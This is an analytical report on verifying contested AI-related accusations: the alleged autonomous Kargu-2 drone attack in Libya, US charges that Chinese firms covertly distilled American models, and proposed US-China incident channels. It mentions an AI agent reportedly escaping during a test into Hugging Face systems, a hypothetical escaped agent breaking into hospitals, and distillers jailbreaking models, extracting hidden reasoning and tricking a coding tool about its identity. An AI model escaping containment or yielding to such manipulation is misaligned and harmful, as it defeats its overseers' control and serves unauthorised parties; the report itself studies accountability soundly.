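Many press reports followed at the end of May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and adds "if confirmed" only afterwards. Connecticut Public (2021) reported that such a weapon had "made its wartime debut", but noted that the panel had not explicitly described a death. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* describes the drones as being in "autonomous mode", in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in the panel's account of the offensive. Several outlets also dated the attack to March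 2020, although the panel had given a date only for the start of the offensive.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots changed the meaning of the panel's sentence with an ellipsis. Its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* quotes the panel as saying that fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems", with the Kargu-2 as the example. The shortened version omits the words about ordinary armed drones, along with the "or", so a reader would not know that the panel had left open the possibility that ordinary armed drones were used instead.

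Some of the coverage was more careful. The New York Times put the uncertainty in its headline, *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, includes "allegedly" in its title for the case.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks targets autonomously. According to EurAsian Times, he told Nikkei Asia that it depends on "a manual operator pressing a button" and that the operator can cancel at any time before the strike. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, called the allegation an attempt to create a false impression and said that the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*).

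Neither denial is conclusive. Demir described Turkish procedures, but the panel attributed the offensive to Libyan government forces with Turkish advisers, and Libyan operators may not have followed Turkish rules. Güleryüz's description is also hard to reconcile with the marketing of his company, STM, which had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against targets including people. In 2026, after a military exercise, STM quoted Güleryüz celebrating the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by a swarm of 20 Kargu drones. He called this a world first. That is consistent with his earlier denial if the drones of 2020 lacked this capability, but he may have meant only that the swarm was new.

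### How specialists read the passage

The drone warfare researcher Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first people to write about the passage, thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to attack. But he said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that although the drone could certainly attack people autonomously, "we don't know" whether it did so in Libya. He thought the only real question was whether a single operator had chosen the autonomous setting.

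Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical. He accepted that the Kargu-2 is "open to being used in an autonomous way" but saw no way to know whether anyone had used it autonomously. The offensive also involved rockets and howitzers, so even a confirmed death would be hard to attribute to one weapon.

Two people could also agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree about whether it was autonomous, because they define the term differently. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits over an area and then dives onto a target. Armies have had these for decades. Israel developed the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, in the 1980s, and specialists still disagree over whether to call it an autonomous weapon. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests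 that the Kargu-2 could probably tell people from cars but could not set priorities or apply the law. It also points out that somebody had programmed the drones for the mission, which is itself a form of human control.

McDonald's reading seems the soundest. The panel's evidence that Turkey supplied Kargu-2s is reasonably good, and government forces plausibly used them against retreating troops. There is no public evidence of how the drones selected their targets, or that they killed anyone.

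### Why wreckage and video are not enough

Kallenborn told The Verge that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". A soldier's video of an approaching drone shows its flight path but not whether a person or software is controlling it, and a skilled operator can produce much the same dive as a tracking algorithm.

Wreckage is better evidence of what a weapon was. For one item in its list of embargo breaches, the panel gave a confidence level of more than 80 per cent based on images of wreckage. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys much of its electronics, and UNIDIR warns that even analysts who can examine the inside of a weapon will not always learn what it can do. A surviving chip might also contain targeting software that the operator never switched on.

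The most useful evidence would be records from before and during the flight. It is unclear which of these records the Kargu-2 kept in 2020, but a modern drone system could produce all of them.

| Record | What it could show | Who would probably hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Whether that particular drone could select targets without an operator | The manufacturer and the unit that flew it |
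| Mission file | Whether the operator entered one target, or an area and a type of target | The unit that flew it |
| Control station log | Whether and when an operator approved the strike | The unit that flew it, and perhaps foreign advisers |
| Radio link data | Whether the drone was in contact with an operator during the attack | The same unit, and perhaps an enemy that monitored the signals |

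An investigator would need several of these together. A gap in the radio link does not prove autonomy, because jamming can cut the link just after an operator has approved a target. A logged approval does not prove close human control if the operator approved an area and the software selected a person inside it.

The accused side holds almost all of these records and can edit or delete them, much as checks on AI development depend on the records the developer keeps. Intercepted radio signals are the main exception. The video signal that the Ukrainian border guard intercepted from the tear gas drone is good evidence that somebody was watching the video. If Haftar's troops had monitored a drone during an attack and detected no radio signals, that would have been some evidence of autonomy, though a poor receiver would also have detected none.

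### Where a complaint could have gone

No treaty in 2021 had specific rules on autonomous weapons, so no state could have complained that Turkey or Libya had broken such a rule. According to The New York Times, the panel's report went to the Security Council's sanctions committee for Libya, and the UN declined to comment on it. The committee could consider whether Turkey had broken the embargo by sending the drone, but it had no reason to decide who or what had picked the targets.

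The governments most likely to complain on Haftar's behalf were also in a weak position to do so, since the panel found that Jordan, Russia and the United Arab Emirates had broken the same embargo to help him. The panel called the embargo "totally ineffective". A state could still have taken the matter to the full Security Council as a threat to peace, but it would have needed nine votes and no veto, and its evidence would have been a few lines from the panel.

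In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues that the debate should not have focused on autonomy, because existing law already forbids weapons that cannot tell fighters from civilians, whether or not a human supervises them. The law also protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering, and a retreating column may well include some. A commander who knowingly sends a drone that cannot spare them may be giving an illegal order to show no mercy. The panel recorded other violations of the laws of war in Libya but did not allege that anyone had used the Kargu-2 unlawfully.

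On this view, the most serious version of the claim could have gone to the International Criminal Court. The Security Council had referred Libya to it in 2011, so the court could have prosecuted an individual commander. Nasu is right that a prosecutor would not have to prove the drone was autonomous. But the prosecutor would need to identify a victim, a date and a place, and would still want the mission file to find out what the commander had set the drone to attack.

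### Compliance in the Geneva talks

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted by consensus a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument", which could be used to draft an agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, calls this a significant diplomatic breakthrough.

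The group characterised an autonomous weapon as one "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing", the chair said on the last day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. This would remove part of the difficulty in the Libyan case, because investigators could classify the Kargu-2 by testing an intact one instead of reconstructing an attack. The drone they tested would need the right software, since one sold in 2026 may have abilities that the same model lacked in 2020.

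Sari points out that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the combination that finds and attacks a target can change from one moment to the next, so a state may not know in advance which of its equipment is covered. Even if a rule is easier to apply to a single drone, it could therefore be harder to apply to an army's whole network.

The main prohibitions in the group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), concern how weapons are used. They cover, for example, attacks whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. To prove a violation, an accuser would therefore have to establish what happened in a particular attack, not only that the drone could attack autonomously.

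The draft leaves that task to the state that used the weapon. Each state should review the legality of its own weapons and "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. States may voluntarily exchange information about their reviews, subject to military and commercial secrecy. The draft does not provide for complaints by one state about another, inspections or an outside body to receive reports. It also does not require armies to keep logs of what an operator approved. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported in January 2026 that some participants wanted to restore earlier wording on traceability, which might have supported such a requirement.

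National investigations have some value, because armies do sometimes punish their own soldiers and an honest inquiry would have access to every record in the table. But if Libya or Turkey had investigated the 2020 attacks and cleared itself, no outsider could have checked the result.

Turkey joined the consensus in September on conditions. Its delegate declared that the work should not lead to a legally binding instrument, and that nothing in the report should require states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Turkey has a legitimate reason to protect source code, because an enemy who could read it might learn how to deceive the drone. That reason is weaker for the log of a single attack, which would reveal much less about the software, and Turkey's list does not mention such logs.

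Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a new treaty and the existing treaty's review conference that November the decisive moment. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and members will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

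## American accusations in 2026 that Chinese firms copied AI models

In Libya, the side that flew the drones held almost all the records that could have settled the claim. In 2026, the United States accused Chinese companies of covertly copying American AI models. It was better placed than the accuser in the Libyan case because the American companies that ran the models had logs of the requests. But the two governments had no agreed procedure for complaints about AI. American officials made their case in a memo, a diplomatic cable and a security advisory, and China replied through its embassy and foreign ministry.

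### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers and uses them to train a weaker model. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, such answers can be useful at different stages of training. The most valuable ones include a chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to the answer. Companies usually hide most of this reasoning from users, and copiers try to extract it, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes one technique, in which the copier waits for the model to answer, then tells it to imagine how it got there and write out the steps.

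Much distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and researchers distil models whose owners allow it. The dispute is over distilling another developer's model covertly and without permission.

A provider's logs rarely show why a customer is querying its model. A company testing a coding assistant may send hundreds of thousands of programming questions, and so may a rival collecting training data. The provider can see the questions, answers, account and network address, but not what the customer does with the answers. The BWC's members face a similar problem with a stock of anthrax, because whether it breaches the treaty depends on its purpose.

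Providers therefore look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately run at their maximum allowance, or many accounts that send similar requests. Finding out who is behind the accounts is harder. Chinese developers can buy access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that pass on requests and hide where they came from. Using an intermediary is somewhat suspicious, but any Chinese programmer who wants an American model for ordinary work may also need one to get round the providers' geographic restrictions. To link the traffic to a particular laboratory, an investigator needs further evidence, such as a payment record, an employee's account or secret intelligence.

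### The companies' own accusations

American companies made the accusation before their government did. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' answers, as Just Security reports. The same month, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

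These figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without copying anything. Anthropic's case therefore depends on whether the accounts were fraudulent and coordinated, which only its staff could check in the logs.

According to Fox News, Anthropic also argued that models built through large-scale distillation were unlikely to keep the originals' safety features. If so, the copying is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The argument is plausible, because a company that wants Claude's coding ability doesn't need to copy its refusals. But the company can add its own safeguards, and when a Chinese company publishes its model for anyone to download, outsiders can test for them.

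Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July Anthropic was urging Washington to tighten export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. Anthropic, the main witness, therefore had a stake in the government's response, though that does not make its figures wrong.

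### The memo of 23 April

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal agencies a memo titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. He wrote that the government had "information indicating" that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He wrote that they were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. According to Asia Times, he acknowledged that the resulting copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

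The memo imposed no sanctions. Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. On X he put the claim more strongly, writing that the United States "has evidence" (MeriTalk).

Kratsios did not publish that evidence. His figure of "tens of thousands" of accounts is close to Anthropic's 24,000, so the government may have been repeating the company's count, or it may have had its own intelligence that supported the same conclusion. If it was repeating the count, the memo added official authority to the February accusation but no new evidence. Keeping the evidence secret was defensible, because publishing a detection method teaches copiers how to avoid detection.

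The memo came three weeks before President Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 May. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) warned that it could complicate the visit. Washington may have wanted a grievance to bargain with, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill on the same subject the day before the memo, which explains the date at least as well. The summit cannot explain where the accusation came from, because the companies had already made their charges in February.

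The State Department then asked American diplomats around the world to raise "extraction and distillation" with other governments. Its cable, reported by TechRadar, named the three companies that Anthropic had accused.

### A charge about one model

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026). This accusation was much more useful than the April one because it named a company, a source and a product. Moonshot had also released K3 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its internal parameters, so outsiders could examine the alleged copy without Moonshot's help.

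The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, written after an earlier round of the same argument, suggests how such an examination could work without anybody's logs. Researchers would deliberately distil several known models into new ones, identify the traces each leaves in its copy's language, and then look for those traces in the suspect model. A match would still be ambiguous, because the public internet contains a lot of text written by Claude and ChatGPT, and a developer that trains on web pages will absorb some of it even if it never opens a fake account.

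The same problem affects an argument popular with journalists, that some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude or as an OpenAI product. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) has better evidence. It collects papers published by Chinese universities and companies between 2024 and 2026 that explain how distillation is done, including the adversarial kind. The papers are public, and the researchers who wrote them had no reason to help an American accusation. They show that the practice exists and that Chinese researchers know how to do it, but not that Moonshot used Fable to build K3.

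### The advisory of 8 September

The fullest American statement is the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In it, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024. CyberInsider names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the source models for the last of the six.

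| Company | Alleged period | Models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 listed, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 listed, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Better coding and customer service dialogue |
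| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several Claude and Gemini models | Improving M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Several Claude and GPT-5 models | Improving Step 4's coding and agent functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Billions of tokens of data |

According to the agencies, the companies also spread requests over several providers, switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, and checked whether a provider was spoiling its answers. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. These details are hard to explain as ordinary use. They also suggest that the agencies had some view of the companies' internal systems, since a provider's logs alone would be unlikely to show how a customer evaluates the answers.

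But the section that attributes the campaigns gives conclusions without supporting records, such as a sample of the traffic, a list of accounts or a matching passage from a Chinese company's training data.

The lists also contain mistakes. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released a month later. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before any of the four Claude models on its list existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but then their dates are wrong. Moonshot's list includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which nobody would need a fake account to distil because OpenAI gave it away for anyone to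 download and adapt.

None of this refutes the main charge. It looks like the result of hurried compilation, rather like Russia's confusion of germ strains with storage units in 2022. But the carelessness matters because readers who cannot see the evidence can judge the charge only by how carefully it was prepared.

Two of the agencies' broader claims are weaker than the charges in the table. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies wanted the data badly, but not how much of a finished model's ability came from it. Just Security's more modest claim, that China's gains "did not rest on engineering alone", is easier to defend. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring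 the data, but DeepSeek had stated that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

The other claim is that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them. Awareness is also a weak allegation, since by February anyone in Beijing who read the foreign press knew of the charge. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes a little further and describes a practice that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage but do not direct.

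### China's replies

In April the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called them groundless. The embassy also said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". The day after the September advisory, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described it as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, according to the Associated Press (2026).

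A critique from Fudan University in Shanghai develops this last point, arguing that Washington is using distillation as a label for a new round of technology controls, out of unease about Chinese progress and especially about China's open models. This view has some support, since the American debate moved very quickly from copying to export controls and sanctions, and some advocates of those measures had wanted them before the accusations. But a government can make a true accusation for self-interested reasons.

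The reply that distillation is normal practice is correct, and the American agencies themselves call it "a legitimate and useful technique", but they are complaining about fake accounts, disguised traffic and broken terms of use. A company needs none of these to distil its own model, or one whose owner permits it.

The charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss. Artists, authors and news organisations are suing American AI companies for training models on their work without permission, as CyberScoop notes in its report on the advisory. This makes it awkward for such companies to object when others copy their chatbots' output. They can answer that reading a published book differs from opening thousands of accounts under false names, and that courts will decide whether their own conduct was lawful. Even so, many of the governments that the State Department approached have probably noticed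 the inconsistency. It affects how much sympathy the American companies deserve, but has no bearing on whether Moonshot copied Fable.

China's official replies were general and did not address who had opened the 24,000 accounts, whether Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's answers, whether MiniMax had tried to deceive Claude Code, or whether the laboratories bought access through transfer stations. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web.

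A company's silence is not an admission, particularly if it may face sanctions. The accusations were also hard to answer in detail because the agencies had published no accounts or messages that a company could show belonged to someone else. In Geneva in 2022, Ukraine and the United States could at least respond to Russia's papers. But the Chinese companies know what they trained their models on. Any of them could have described where its data came from or let an outside auditor inspect it, and the charge about K3 was specific enough to deny plainly.

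### What followed, up to December 2026

Congress started work before the memo appeared. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced on 15 April, would require the government to assess attacks on American models, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). This would be a formal procedure for handling accusations, but a purely American one, in which American officials investigate on behalf of American companies. The bill had still not passed in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

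In June, Trump signed a national security memorandum that included an order to protect American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release of K3 in July "compressed a year's worth of unresolved AI policy debate into a single news cycle".

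Much of that debate was about the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. A listing could seriously harm an AI company that depends on American chips. But by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), and a month later Hansen was still asking for such listings.

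The companies could act before anyone had proved the accusations. In October Anthropic reported further large-scale attempts to copy Claude. It stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, which had been one way to extract reasoning, and separated its older models from its newer ones. The September advisory had recommended going further by subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that with every false alarm, an ordinary customer would unknowingly get worse answers. The tactic might help a later inquiry, since a peculiar planted answer that turned up in a Chinese model would be good evidence of where that model's training data came from.

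On 20 November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a partner committee found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. It recommended penalizing those responsible. The same finding also blamed American firms for "helping supply the data" that trains Chinese models. Some of the report's material is in a classified annex, so outsiders still could not see all the evidence seven months after Kratsios wrote that the United States had it.

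### How the case differs from Russia's complaint

In the 2022 case, Russia had captured the documents, and the accused governments had their own copies of many of them. In the distillation dispute, private companies hold the evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the logs, and the Chinese developers have the training data. The American government probably has its own intelligence, but it depends on the American companies for much of what it knows, and they decide what to hand over. They have commercial reasons to report an attack by a Chinese rival and fewer reasons to report that the traffic came from a paying customer they failed to check.

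A neutral examination would be easier than it was in Ukraine, because inspectors could check the American evidence without entering a war zone or even China. The companies could let a few outside specialists, perhaps from countries with no large AI industry, inspect the logs for the 24,000 accounts in confidence. The specialists could confirm the count, judge whether the accounts had worked together and say how strongly the evidence linked them to a particular laboratory. They would need the Chinese training data to establish what the laboratory had done with the answers. The need to protect customers' privacy and intelligence sources would limit what they saw, but it justifies restricting an inspection more than refusing one.

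The nearest thing to an international record is *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents. An AI system wrote the summary, and the page carries a warning that it does not represent the organisation's views. The summary begins by reporting an accusation, but its next sentence states as fact that "this industrial-scale theft violates intellectual property rights". A later reader could easily mistake the accusation for a finding.

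Russia's accusation and the American one were both flatly denied, but the American one is much better supported. Russia published many documents, but most described public health work. The United States published little, but two competing companies had independently reported the same conduct, the technique is cheap and known to work, and Chinese researchers have described it in print. It is very likely that some Chinese developers covertly collected large amounts of data from American models. The charge about Fable and K3 is plausible but unverified, and the claims about the "critical core" and the Chinese government's role have the least support. Russia's case was easier to test, however, because anyone could read the Turkish manufacturer's letter and see that it contradicted the charge. A false item in the American advisory could go unnoticed unless it conflicted with a release date.

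Russia also accused two governments of breaking a treaty that all three had joined, whereas the American agencies allege that companies violated "terms of use", which are private contracts between a provider and its customers. No treaty mentions distillation, and according to the University of Virginia's commentary, the uncertainty over whether it is acceptable is a more serious problem than the technical difficulty of preventing it. The closest thing to a rule that both the American and Chinese governments have accepted is a September 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. It is doubtful that answers a provider sells to anyone with an account are trade secrets. To invoke the pledge, Washington would also have to show that the Chinese government supported the copying,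 but its own agencies say only that the government likely knew about it.

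## Proposed US-China channels for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, less than three weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of covertly copying AI models. Officials have described the channel as a way for the two governments to warn each other, so it would not have dealt with the dispute over copying.

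### Notifying and complaining

When a government notifies another of an incident, it reports what happened and what it knows. A notice requires only an event that the other side would want to know about, and the recipient can act on it without admitting anything. A complaint alleges that the recipient broke a rule and asks it to account for its conduct, so it requires both a rule and a state to accuse.

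Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escapes from an American laboratory and starts breaking into Chinese hospital computers. The United States could notify China of the model's name, the time of the escape and the network addresses the agent is using. China could complain that the United States had failed to control a dangerous experiment.

A message from China that an American model is attacking its hospitals is harder to classify. Chinese officials might intend it as a request for help, and American officials might read it as an accusation. The sender can lower the risk of a misreading by describing the attack without assigning blame, much as the OPCW confirmed that grenades in Ukraine had held tear gas without naming the side that dropped them.

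### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI then lapsed for two years.

The proposed channels came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the agencies involved, notes that Washington issued no parallel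 statement.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but officials held them about four months later, in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The arrangement gave the talks a senior American sponsor, since Bessent also leads the trade negotiations, but it could expose them to tariff disputes.

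The incident channel came out of Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' nearly identical sentences about it side by side. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term, while the Chinese text has "AI incidents". The White House promised the next round of the dialogue "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026". They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

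Officials have added little since. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods of testing models before release, and described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

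Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the official Chinese news agency's report, is vaguer. It quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain "under human control" but mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel. Bessent's description is therefore the main evidence for the military commitment.

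It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. A commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026), published in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, had a caption that still described the round as due that month, and there seems to be no public report of a meeting since. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Two designs

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has published two proposals that would fill in much of what the governments left out. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing series of meetings. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, proposes an emergency line that could operate within such a dialogue or alongside it.

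| | AI Risk and Incident Dialogue | Dedicated channel for urgent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who talks to whom | A coordinating group under appointed representatives, with subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists | The US State Department and its technical partner call China's foreign ministry and internet regulator, or the reverse |
| What triggers contact | A regular timetable; for emergencies, procedures that the dialogue would write | An event in which an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response |
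| What they exchange | Definitions, and information on risks, incidents and domestic rules | Technical facts about the incident, in a standard form |
| What follows | Consultation and a review after an incident | Nothing compulsory |

The dialogue would have four functions: to develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, establish notification procedures, and consult after an incident. Starting with definitions makes sense, because a promise to report "serious incidents" means little until both governments agree on which events are serious. Consultation would be the most delicate function, because officials reviewing an accident would want to know why it happened, and the government whose laboratory had failed would have to explain itself. An exchange that began with a notification could then become something close to a complaint.

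Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their model. Under it, American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The precedent is mixed, because China cancelled the maritime talks, among others, in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The maritime talks resumed in 2024.

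For the emergency line, Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests advanced models. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator, which could also take the lead. The American end could be modeled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with Moscow and has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. In the AI version, the deputy would come from CAISI.

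Elmgren and Koh say a call would be justified if, for example, thieves with no link to a government stole a model and spread it across the world's networks, or a compromised AI system attacked infrastructure in several countries. Their definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines. They would limit the line to facts and exclude attribution, intelligence exchange and disputes over AI policy. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because the latter sounds like a regulatory duty.

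Not everyone would set the threshold so high. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wants the two governments to tell each other about "unexpected frontier model behavior" and newly found vulnerabilities as well as large failures. Xiao, who is deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. The escape would count as unexpected behaviour on Xiao's list, but it probably fell short of a threat requiring a large-scale response. A high threshold spares both governments a stream of trivial alerts, but it also excludes the near misses they could learn most from.

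### Who would answer

An alert is useful only if it reaches somebody who understands it and can act on it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. In the United States, CAISI knows how to test models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The security agencies have more authority, but few of their staff specialise in testing the most advanced models. In China, several ministries share responsibility for AI, and none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of advanced models.

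The proposed pairing of diplomats with technical staff would narrow this gap, but CAISI has been an unstable partner. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head four days after he started because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the office to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

The 2024 Geneva meeting shows what can go wrong, though observers disagree about the cause. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into trade and politics. Asia Society blames both governments for relying on generalists. On either account, the two delegations could not have handled a technical emergency together.

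### The conditions Chinese experts set

The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several Chinese views from the time of the May summit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out the most detailed conditions. Cai said that exchanges must be reciprocal and that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". The exchanges should be limited to serious dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems, and security should not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI or scientific exchange. Cai also said that poorer countries should have a part in making global rules, so that a few technological powers do not set them alone.

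Joint definitions, the first function of the proposed dialogue, would meet the objection to American rules, but the standard notice could raise it again. Elmgren and Koh suggest basing the notice on a reporting framework from the OECD, of which China is not a member, and on two American sources, the AI Incident Database and a research centre's classification. Cai could fairly object that groups friendly to the United States had written the form before talks with China began. Chinese officials would need to bring their own draft, but according to Xiao, Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda.

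Reciprocity is also hard to achieve. If American companies run more of the most advanced systems, or disclose more, the United States will send most of the notices even under identical rules, and the number each country sends will be a poor test of its good faith.

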